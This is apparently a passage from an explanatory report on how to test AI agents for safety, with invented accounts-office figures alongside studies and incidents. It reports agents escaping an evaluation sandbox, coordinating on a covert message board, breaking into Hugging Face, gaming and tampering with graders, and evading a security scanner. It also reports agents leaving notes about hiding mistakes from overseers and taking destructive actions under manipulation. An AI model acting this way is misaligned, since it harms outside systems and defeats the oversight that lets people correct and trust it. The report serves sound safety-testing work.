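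Claude Opus 4.5 went from none to all 401, although it had been the safest of the nine models in the earlier test. So a model that resists one dangerous combination may be very vulnerable to another, and a list of abilities would not reveal the difference. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* also found large differences between models. Splitting harmful requests across files and agents made some of its five models more compliant, but Qwen3.6-Plus remained robust in every condition.

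### Plans whose steps all passed

A plan can also break a rule even when a safety check has approved each step. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues from a 2026 AAAI symposium, studied 14 office scenarios in finance, security and human resources. A language model wrote an ordinary-sounding request for each scenario, then divided the work into three subtasks. In one case, a user wanted board members to see live customer figures on their own devices. The plan was to collect the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service, without the approval company policy required.

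Two safety classifiers passed all 42 subtasks. Two other language models then compared each whole plan with the company's written policies and agreed that 10 of the 14 plans (71%) broke one. With so few scenarios, the true share could be from about 42% to 92%. The researchers had also selected requests partly because they could get past filters, and nobody carried out the plans.

The result is weaker evidence of an interaction than it first appears. One of the two models that judged the whole plans also looked for violations within single steps, and found one in each of the 14 plans. Some of these may be false alarms, since the same model flagged 36% of requests rewritten to comply with policy. Still, a better check of single steps might have caught many of the violations. Ahad and colleagues offer a proof that no improvement to single-step checks could make them match a check of the whole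 plan, but the proof assumes that every step is safe by itself. A check of the whole plan caught all ten violations, though its verdict was part of the definition of a violation.

### When a third bad influence reduces the harm

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a full factorial experiment, which tests every combination of its factors. It varied three influences on an agent: how its user treated it, what other agents told it, and what its long-term memory contained. Each could be good, neutral or bad. For example, a bad user pressed the agent to act before getting approval, and a bad memory might record earlier cases in which acting first had seemed normal. The researchers tested six frontier models on the same 210 tasks under 16 of the 27 possible combinations.

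Agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases with no bad influence, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with three. Two bad influences raised the rate by about 44 points, an average of 22 each, so a third would have brought it to around 80% if the effects added up.

Perhaps models become suspicious when everything around them pushes in the same direction, but the totals are not enough to establish that. Setting every factor to its worst level need not produce the worst behaviour. A team that tested only the combination of a pushy user, careless colleagues and a corrupted memory would have underestimated the danger.

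### How a good prediction can miss a theft

Liu measured average scores, which depended mostly on whether the agent had tools. The skills studies counted harmful events that almost never happened unless two particular parts were both present. Both results can be true, because a model that predicts an average well can still miss a rare event. Zhang and colleagues reported failure rates for pairs of updates of 1.5% to 18% of eligible cases, and an average could hide those failures too.

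Suppose the accounts team builds its assistant from three optional parts: an invoice reader, a memory store and a payment tool. Without any of them it handles 40% of a standard set of tasks correctly. The reader adds 30 points, memory adds 10 and the payment tool adds 15. But when all three are on, the assistant pays a forger in 2% of runs. (These figures are also invented.)

| Parts switched on | Tasks handled correctly | Runs that pay a forger |
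|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% |
| Reader | 70% | 0% |
| Memory | 50% | 0% |
| Payment | 55% | 0% |
| Reader and memory | 80% | 0% |
| Reader and payment | 85% | 0% |
| Memory and payment | 65% | 0% |
| All three, predicted by addition | 95% | 0% |
| All three, measured | 93% | 2% |

A team that tested the first seven configurations would predict 95% success for the eighth and find 93%, which most people would call a good prediction. But the team would also predict no thefts, and an office that used the eighth configuration to handle 1,000 invoices a week would pay a forger about 20 times.

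Even an additive model fitted to all eight success rates does not reveal the theft. It explains 99.9% of the variance in those rates and is wrong about the complete assistant by only one point, because two points in one configuration are small beside the 30 points that the reader adds in every configuration. The team has to model thefts separately from successes and run the configuration in which thefts occur.

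A single safety score has a similar weakness. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score from four safety benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88. The combined score may therefore reflect almost no consistent differences between models.

### What a full safety experiment would measure

None of these studies ran every combination of an agent's components on a current model and measured safety. With five parts, such an experiment would have 32 configurations, all doing the same tasks. At least one part should be protective, such as a tool that confirms new bank details with the supplier, because some failures occur only when a protection is missing. The tasks should include ordinary requests as well as harmful ones, and some should span several sessions, so that memory can matter. For every run, the researchers would record:

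- whether the agent completed the user's task
- whether it met the danger at all, for instance by opening the forged invoice
- whether it attempted a forbidden action, and whether the action took effect
- the closest available step when the harm itself was impossible, such as drafting a payment to the forger for a clerk to send

The last measurement, like the written orders in the proposed transfer experiment, would help distinguish a change in what the agent can do from a change in what it chooses to do.

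To detect the eight-point interaction between memory and payment in the first table, with the usual error rates, the researchers need about 200 runs for each of the table's four cells. In the full experiment, each cell is spread over eight configurations, so 25 runs of each configuration are enough, or 800 in total. But that experiment would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs in only one of those eight configurations, in 2% of its runs, because the failure would raise the average for its cell by only 0.25 percentage points.

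To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of a configuration's runs, the researchers need about 300 runs of each of the 32 configurations, or 9,600 in total. At the prices Bhardwaj reports, this would cost between about $290 and $144,000 for one model. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that the next model may not have the same interactions. Five parts have 26 possible interactions, so testing each with a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce about one false alarm on average. The researchers should repeat any surprising result on new runs, since not all of Liu's most striking reversals recurred when tested again.

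Changing one part at a time takes fewer runs than testing every combination. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says a series of these comparisons is usually enough to find the first claim about a component that the evidence doesn't support. It also warns that the effect of removing a part applies only to the configuration it was removed from.

The accounts team never sees the theft if it starts with the bare assistant and tries each part by itself. It does see the theft if it starts with the complete assistant, and it can then remove one part at a time, putting each back before removing the next, to find that the theft stops when any of the three parts is missing. Testing five parts this way takes six configurations, or 1,800 runs at 300 each. This method would still miss a theft that occurs only when two parts are missing, for example when a customer has switched off both the tool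 that confirms bank details and another part that would have caught the forgery.

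## Do sandbox tests match what agents do with live permissions?

All of these experiments would use a simulated bank, because no company wants to pay real money to forgers to measure how often its agent would do so. This is a particular problem for an agent built in stages, because the permission that can do the most harm is often tested less realistically than the others. The accounts team can test version 1 on copies of real invoices, since reading them does no harm, and it can test memory with real supplier records. But it can test the payment tool, the last and most dangerous part, only with a simulated bank until the company connects the tool to a real account.

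### How a sandbox differs from real use

A sandbox can mislead the team in at least five ways:

- Its data and tools are too tidy. The fake bank always answers "paid", but a real bank sometimes makes the payment and then fails to reply. An assistant that tries again after a missing reply will pay the supplier twice, and no test with the fake bank will show this.
- It has few people in it. Real staff interrupt, change their minds and contradict each other, and strangers can write to the assistant too.
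- It may have the wrong permissions. A developer who runs the assistant from their own account may give it access to folders that the live version can't open, and testers sometimes switch off safeguards on purpose.
- Its runs are short. A ten-minute test can't show what an agent does after a day of being stuck, and the forged invoice does its damage only after three weeks.
- The model may recognise the test and behave differently.

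Running more tests doesn't correct the error that arises when the assistant recognises it is being tested. For illustration, suppose it would pay an unconfirmed account in 2% of real runs, but it recognises 80% of test runs as tests and never makes such a payment in those. The team would measure a rate of 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate. Ten times as many runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still centre on 0.4%.

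### Real accounts and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) removed several of these differences. For two weeks in February 2026, they ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with a command line, storage and persistent memory. The machines were isolated from the researchers' own computers, but the agents had real email accounts and talked to real people on Discord, a chat service. Twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents and found at least ten significant security breaches. Three of their cases show that these faults would have been hard to find by testing components separately.

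In the first, a researcher who did not own the agent emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret, then to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, the agent suggested resetting its whole email account, and the researcher approved twice. The agent then wiped its local email setup and reported success. Its owner had to reinstall the setup by hand, and the email was still on the provider's server.

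The components involved were the command line and an email client with no delete tool. A component test could have shown that the tool was missing, and a script could have shown that a local reset leaves messages on the server. Neither would have shown that the agent would use the reset to make up for the missing tool. The agent asked the wrong person for approval, and the missing tool led it to a more destructive action, although developers may assume that an agent with fewer tools is safer.

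In the second case, a researcher changed their Discord name to match the owner's and made privileged requests in a channel where the agent already distrusted them. The agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent could not see the earlier conversation there, so it accepted the name. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

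This fault involved the chat service's identity data, the separation between channels and the agent's permission to change its own files. A test of the identity check alone would have passed in the first channel and given false reassurance. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before anyone succeeded, so even a series of failed attacks was weak evidence of safety. As a partial fix, Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the standing instructions, where it would be available in every channel.

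In the third case, a researcher persuaded the agent to help write a constitution for the chat server. The agent saved a link to it in memory, but the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, and on one of them the agent emailed another agent to try to manipulate it into shutting down. When the researcher added a list of banned members and asked the agent to enforce it, the agent removed people from the server. The agent also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

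The components in this case were the memory store, the outside document and the permission to manage the server. The memory store correctly returned the link the agent had saved. A check of the document on the day the agent saved the link would also have found nothing wrong. The case resembles the forged invoice, except that the harmful text did not have to enter memory.

One agent refused to follow encoded instructions, commands hidden in an image and more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags. A team that tried only obvious attacks like these could approve an agent that can be manipulated in an ordinary conversation.

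Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures were possible, not to measure how often they happen. They report giving the agents wider access than OpenClaw does by default and not following its security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people reach an agent through chat. The results therefore apply to a custom configuration under attack from experts, and provide little evidence of how often a well-configured assistant would fail in an ordinary office.

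### When the test environment is part of the failure

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text called a flag. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, an internally run package service that could reach the internet.

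OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found the notes and began to reply, although they were supposed to work in isolation. Agents also found ways to reach the internet through the service. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July after an outage, it wiped this improvised message board, but agents had built another by July 8.

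Between July 10 and 13, agents used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face and look for solutions to their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that 1,206 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and that more than 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*).

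Several parts of the test contributed, including the choice of tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700 (0.93 ÷ 198 against 0.07 ÷ 700). Agents that had more room to reason also used the board more. Ordinary work seldom puts an agent under the pressure of very long runs and so many tasks that may be impossible.

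OpenAI had also left out its product safeguards, because it wanted to know the most that the models could do. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. Adding the scaffold and standing instructions from its products could cut that rate more than 100-fold, a far larger effect than Gringras found for scaffolds that only answer questions. The figure is a preliminary best case and also comes from a test rather than live use, but it suggests that the sandbox was much more dangerous than the product would have been.

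A sandbox test with safeguards removed measures what a model is able to do, but it can badly overstate how often the finished product will do it. Keeping the safeguards in place brings the test closer to live use, but may hide what would happen if they failed. The same sandbox therefore can't easily measure both what the model can do and how the product will behave in live use. The accounts team needs to know whether the safeguards were on before it uses the result to set a payment limit.

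### Recognising the test can make behaviour worse

In the Hugging Face incident, recognising a test made agents behave worse, whereas people usually worry that it will make a model behave better. Some agents found the published paper and code for ExploitGym and read that its grader checks both that the agent has the right flag and that it found the flag by exploiting the intended flaw. Most agents had already obtained the flag by cheating but believed that this was not enough, and in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days afterwards.

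OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning about the grader "metagaming". The reasoning was mistaken, because OpenAI's own version of the grader never checked the second condition, so the extra attacks could not improve the score. OpenAI also reports that agents sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs to hide the cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts it found changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received.

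Not all the agents treated the sandbox as a game in which nothing was real. One reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others read the message board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join.

Test results are hard to correct for an agent recognising that it is being tested, because recognition can change its behaviour in different ways. An accounts assistant might take extra care with payments, which would make it look safer than it is. It might instead search the test machine for the expected answers, which it would have no reason to do at work. The team has to read the trajectories to find out which happened, and the model's written reasoning may not mention that it recognised the test.

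### Testing the sandbox itself

OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining unknown flaws in the package service. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, interviewed in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), argues that the environment was never truly sealed because it was connected to that service. Both explanations can be right. The agents reached the internet through flaws that OpenAI did not know about, but they built the first message board without them, using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software.

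That first board arose because the test environment combined shared storage, which is normal for a package service, with shared credentials, which are convenient. Together they broke the requirement that runs stay separate. A simple integration test could have found this without any model, by having one run write a file to the service and a second run try to read it.

An OpenAI employee also told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default, although it carefully monitored its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its monitors of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate uses the August version of the monitoring system, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

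An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the board or its significance. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

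Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their test environments will contain the agents. The danger is much smaller for an accounts assistant, but the team should still check that its fake bank has no connection to the real one.

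### Replaying earlier misbehaviour

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with another internal model, which OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access, it saw behaviour that its pre-release tests had missed.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training small language models. Staff told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, so a shorter test, or one using a less persistent model, would have missed the problem. In another case, the model disguised a credential so a security scanner would not recognise it.

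OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain instructions over longer runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session. To check the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

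Replay makes a sandbox less artificial because the tasks and files come from real work. But OpenAI warns that a replay, like any rerun of an agent, may not reproduce the original misbehaviour. A clean replay can therefore mean either that the safeguards worked or that the model never attempted to misbehave.

To tell these apart, a team has to count attempts. Suppose it replays ten environments, the model misbehaves in four, and the monitor catches all four. (These figures are invented.) The calculation used for clean runs also gives an upper bound on the monitor's miss rate, m:

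(1 − m)⁴ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.53

The monitor could still miss about half of such attempts. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays or attempts, so a rate can't be calculated. OpenAI also designed the safeguards in response to these failures, so they may do less well on new ones.

### The German wiki

Much less is public about another OpenAI incident that reached a system outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and used it to share tips on cheating in evaluation tasks. Willison's timeline begins on May 24. A human moderator noticed the unwanted pages on June 2 and cleaned them up, but from June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

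OpenAI did not say in its first statement what it had known or when. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had learned of the problem weeks earlier and kept it quiet.

### Which test would have caught each incident

With hindsight, it is possible to name the earliest kind of test that would probably have exposed each fault.

| Incident | Earliest test likely to catch it | What the test needed |
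|---|---|---|
| Email account reset | Whole-agent | A stranger asking for a deletion that the agent has no tool for |
| Owner's name faked in a new channel | Integration | The real model and a second channel |
| Constitution edited by an outsider | Integration | A document that changes after the agent saves the link |
| Results posted to GitHub | Whole-agent | Conflicting instructions and more than an hour |
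| First message board in Artifactory | Integration | Two separate runs with the same credentials |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Live monitoring | Someone able and willing to stop the run |
| Edits to the German wiki | Probably live monitoring | Too little is public to rule out an earlier test |

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a whole-agent test, so a better whole-agent test is not an obvious answer to it. A thorough security review of Artifactory might have found some of the flaws first. But a team can't count on finding every flaw, so it also has to watch what agents do during tests.

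No incident in the table has a component test as its answer, but component tests may still be useful. When one finds a fault before release, the developer repairs it and there is no incident to report. Published incidents include only the failures that developers' tests missed, so they make those tests look worse than they are.

Published incidents are a selected sample in other ways too, because someone has to notice an incident, recognise its cause and decide to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, notes that OpenAI's framework for reporting incidents is voluntary. Booth reports that state laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI did not have to disclose the Hugging Face incident.

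The reports also don't give failure rates. Forlini describes a model in training that left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans. OpenAI counted 27 such notes and called them relatively infrequent, but 27 in a thousand runs would be a much more serious problem than 27 in ten million. Another model left itself notes about hiding mistakes from the person overseeing it, and OpenAI said only that this had happened "many" times. The accounts team can learn from an incident that a failure is possible and get an idea for a test, but it can't use the incident to estimate how likely the failure is in its own assistant.

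### Small live permissions or a better simulation

A team that doubts its sandbox is realistic can improve the simulation, or let the agent do a little real work and watch it closely. OpenAI favours doing both. It argues that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so developers should start with limited access and keep the ability to pause or reverse a release. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) likewise advises organisations to consider live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to halt an agent mid-task.

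In the accounts office, the two methods measure different things. The rate of theft is

P(theft) = P(forged invoice) × P(assistant pays, given a forged invoice)

A team can learn from live work how often forged invoices arrive and what they look like. But forgeries are rare, so live work is a poor way to measure how the agent handles them. If one invoice in 10,000 is forged, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 live invoices include none. In a simulation, the team can send the agent 300 forged invoices in an afternoon, but has to guess what forgers will do.

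Staged release also depends on noticing mistakes quickly. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 payments a week, each up to $50, and suppliers take six weeks to complain about missing money. The assistant will have made 6,000 payments before the first complaint. If 1% go to the wrong account, the loss is about 60 payments, worth up to $3,000. With a limit of $500 per payment, it could reach $30,000. The team can shorten the delay by phoning a sample of suppliers every week to ask whether the money arrived.

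A payment limit is a simple way to keep a live permission small. Many other permissions can't be kept small. For example, a single email can give away the whole supplier list. When OpenAI's model posted its results on GitHub, the company quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This was harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it. Staged release suits actions whose effects are limited, reversible and likely to be noticed soon. For other actions, the team needs a better simulation or a gate.

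A useful step between the two is to have the assistant work on the real mail as it arrives, still with the stand-in payment tool, while a clerk makes the actual payment. A mistake by the assistant then loses no money as long as the clerk checks the account independently. The data and people are real, and much of what would reveal the test is gone. However, the stand-in tool still never fails to reply, and the assistant may notice that a "paid" invoice isn't yet on the bank statement.

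### Checking a sandbox against live work

A sandbox can look realistic without predicting live behaviour, so the team should write down its prediction before going live and compare it with what happens. Thefts are too rare for this comparison, so the team should predict something more common, such as how often the assistant tries to pay an unconfirmed account. These attempts do no harm if the same gate is in place in both settings.

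Suppose the assistant makes such an attempt on 2% of invoices in the sandbox. To detect a live rate of 4%, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 20% chance of missing a real difference, the team needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140 invoices

in each setting. An office that handles 1,000 invoices a week would have enough in eight days. If the rates differ, the team can copy the live invoices into the sandbox and run them again. If the sandbox then gives the live rate, the original test invoices were unrealistic. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be the tools, the permissions or recognition of the test.

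A single matching number could be a coincidence, so the sandbox should also predict the effect of changes. If a new standing instruction halves the attempts in the sandbox, it should roughly halve them in live work too. OpenAI reports evidence of this kind for its long-running model, which behaved more safely in actual use when OpenAI improved its results on tests based on real incidents. OpenAI published no figures, so other developers can't judge how close the match was.

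Even a good match between sandbox and live behavior covers only the situations that occurred in both. Eight days of live invoices may include no forgeries, in which case the company can't check whether the assistant handles them as it did in the sandbox. Staff could send the live assistant a few forged invoices that direct payment to a bank account the company controls. The assistant would have little reason to treat these as a test, and if it paid one, the company would keep the money.

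## How long a test result stays valid as the agent changes

Suppose the live figures match the sandbox figures, and the company lets the assistant pay suppliers without asking. The assistant keeps changing after that. Its memory gains supplier records every day, the model's provider releases a new version, and outside developers update their tools. Some agents also write their own tools. If every change invalidated the old test results, they would last only until the next memory entry, so the team has to decide which changes invalidate which results.

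### Agents that learn from their own work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how an agent's safety changes when it alters its own parts. In two of their experiments, they gave an agent the same 160 requests for malicious software before and after changes meant to make it better at ordinary programming.

| What changed | Model | Refused before | Refused after | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
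|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Order and number of model calls | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

An agent worked through a set of software repairs three times and saved summaries of its strategies in memory. It then refused 87 requests, compared with 159 when its memory was empty, although the model had not changed. Because the test compared only an empty memory with a full one, it can't show whether the strategies caused the drop or whether any long text about coding would have done the same.

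In the other experiment, a program searched for the arrangement of model calls that solved the most programming problems. The winning arrangement wrote three answers and combined them into one. Though this looks harmless, the combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a malware request can be the most harmful one.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short work histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, a shortcut had earned good feedback but was wrong for the new request. One medical agent had learned to reassure people, and told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without the memory. These models are several generations old. The researchers also designed the histories to mislead, so the figure is weak evidence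 of how often ordinary memories lead agents to take harmful shortcuts.

In a longer simulation, a customer service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds. Its answers to ten test questions stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was a single simulated history, so it doesn't show how common such collapses are, but it does show that a good test result at round 50 can be out of date by round 60.

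### Bad parts and ordinary accumulation

Some of this damage comes from a single faulty part that a check could find before the agent uses it. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the samples. When the researchers told the agents to assess each project's safety first, two models refused about 69%.

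Tools that the agents wrote themselves were harder to judge. In each of 25 cases, an agent did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the tool it had made. It was then given a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. The second task went wrong in an average of 65.5% of cases across eight models, with a range of 56% to 76%. In about half of these failures, the saved tool had been faulty from the start. In the other half, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new task needed. Scanning the tool when the agent wrote it could catch only the first kind of failure.

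Damage from memories that accumulate through ordinary use is even harder to deal with, because there may be no bad entry to find. The refund record was accurate, and the customer really was pleased. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The team therefore has to test the assistant with its current memory loaded, and repeat the test as memory grows.

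Shao and colleagues recommend keeping earlier versions so that an agent can return to a state that passed. In the accounts office, restoring last month's memory would remove a forged account number, but it would also bring back the old details of every supplier who really had changed banks.

### When the model changes underneath

A company that replaces an agent's model usually keeps the same memory and instructions and expects the same behaviour. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation with three recent open models. Each model received the same description of its role, the same record of times it had resisted pressure, and 96 workplace cases in which someone challenged its decision to follow a rule.

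When asked beforehand, every model promised strong compliance in every run. Under pressure, Gemma 4 31B followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. Chance would not easily explain Gemma's lead over either model, although the lead over DeepSeek only just met that standard. The role description and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but made no clear difference to the other two. Standing instructions that improve an agent's compliance on one model may therefore have no effect when the agent moves to another.

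Kang and colleagues conclude that swapping between GLM and DeepSeek preserved the agent's behaviour, because the difference of 0.7 points was within the noise. This conclusion is too strong, because failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that any difference is small. The 95% interval runs from −1.8 to +3.5 points, so a company moving from DeepSeek to GLM could still see violations rise from 5.5% to 9%.

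Sometimes the team doesn't know that the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that was large in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in eight identical runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same, and they attribute the difference to a silent update, but eight exact zeros might also mean that something in the measurement had broken.

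### Which results survive which change

None of the changes on this list invalidates every earlier test result. Which results a change invalidates depends on whether the test used the live model and whether the change alters the model's input.

| Change | Results that still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Memory fills up | Tests of the tools' code and the payment gate | The model's choices, with the current memory |
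| New model | Tests of code, including those with scripted model replies | Everything that used the live model |
| New code in an outside tool | Tests of the other tools' code | That tool and whatever receives its output |
| New description of an outside tool | Tests of code | The model's choices, since the description is in its prompt |
| A tool the agent wrote | Tests of existing code | The tool, its use in each new setting, and whether it offers a way around the gate |
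| Higher payment limit | Tests of reading and memory | The limit itself, and whether the error rate is low enough for larger sums |

When a part is added, a map of likely interactions like the one Zhang and colleagues built can help fill in the last column, because it updates only the area around the new part. Silent updates never appear in the first column, so the team also needs to run a small test on a schedule, even when no one has reported a change.

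### Comparing rates instead of single runs

Rerunning old tests after a change is called regression testing. When an agent fails a test it used to pass, the change may not be the cause. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that a silent change was the cause, but two runs are too few to rule out chance.

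*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions reach a different outcome, such as paying an invoice or asking a person:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

It recommends using one fixed set of requests and one fresh set. Measuring how often the old and new versions disagree is a good way to find cases worth reading, but some disagreement will appear even when nothing has changed. If the assistant makes a mistake at random in 2% of runs, two runs of the same version will disagree in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 3.9% of cases. The team should therefore first measure how often repeated runs of the old version disagree.

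Another method is to run each task many times and require a minimum pass rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 50 runs, with a required rate of 100% for safety-critical tasks. But by the 3/n rule, an agent that passes all 50 runs could still have a failure rate of about 6%.

Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of test runs. After 50 or 100 runs, the 95% interval extends below 85%, so the result is inconclusive. After 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

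### A model change in the accounts office

Suppose the provider is about to withdraw the assistant's model. The team again counts blocked attempts to pay an unconfirmed account, which the old model makes on about 2% of test invoices. Before running the tests, the team decides to tolerate an increase of at most one percentage point.

If the two models are really equally good, the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below one point is about

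n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,100 runs per model

The 95% interval for the change is

(p_new − p_old) ± 1.96 × √(p_old(1 − p_old)/n + p_new(1 − p_new)/n)

The new model passes if the whole interval is below +1 point and fails if the whole interval is above it. Here are three possible results, with invented counts:

| Runs per model | Attempts, old model | Attempts, new model | Change in points | 95% interval | Verdict |
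|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 (2.0%) | 14 (2.8%) | +0.8 | −1.1 to +2.7 | Inconclusive |
| 3,100 | 62 (2.0%) | 65 (2.1%) | +0.1 | −0.6 to +0.8 | Pass |
| 3,100 | 62 (2.0%) | 124 (4.0%) | +2.0 | +1.2 to +2.8 | Fail |

The first row is the dangerous one, because a hurried team might call it a pass. An ordinary significance test would find no difference between the models, but the new model could be making more than twice as many attempts.

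At the prices Bhardwaj reports, 6,200 runs cost between about $190 and $93,000. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear, can reduce the number of runs. In Bhardwaj's example of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 80%, a fixed test needs 109 runs, while a sequential test needs on average about 52 if the agent has not become worse and 34 if it has. The team should also run both models in the same week, while the old one is still available, because a stored result from last year may reflect a different mailbox or bank simulator. Running the test 3,100 times on the same 50 invoices gives much weaker evidence than running it on 3,100 different invoices.

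Increases within the tolerance can also add up. If the team compares each version only with the one before, ten updates that each add just under a percentage point could raise the rate from 2% to nearly 12%, even if every test correctly shows an increase within tolerance. The team should instead compare each version with the one the company first approved.

Rare failures require many more runs. The team would need about 15,700 runs per model to show that a theft rate of 0.1% hasn't doubled. This is another reason to track blocked attempts and rely on the gate to prevent thefts.

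### What European and American rules require

Lawmakers also have to decide how long an approval lasts. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. The law treats a substantially modified system as a new one, which needs a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

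These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications and scoring people's credit among the high-risk uses, but not paying suppliers. The accounts assistant would probably fall outside the rule until the company used it for something like deciding which private customers may pay in instalments.

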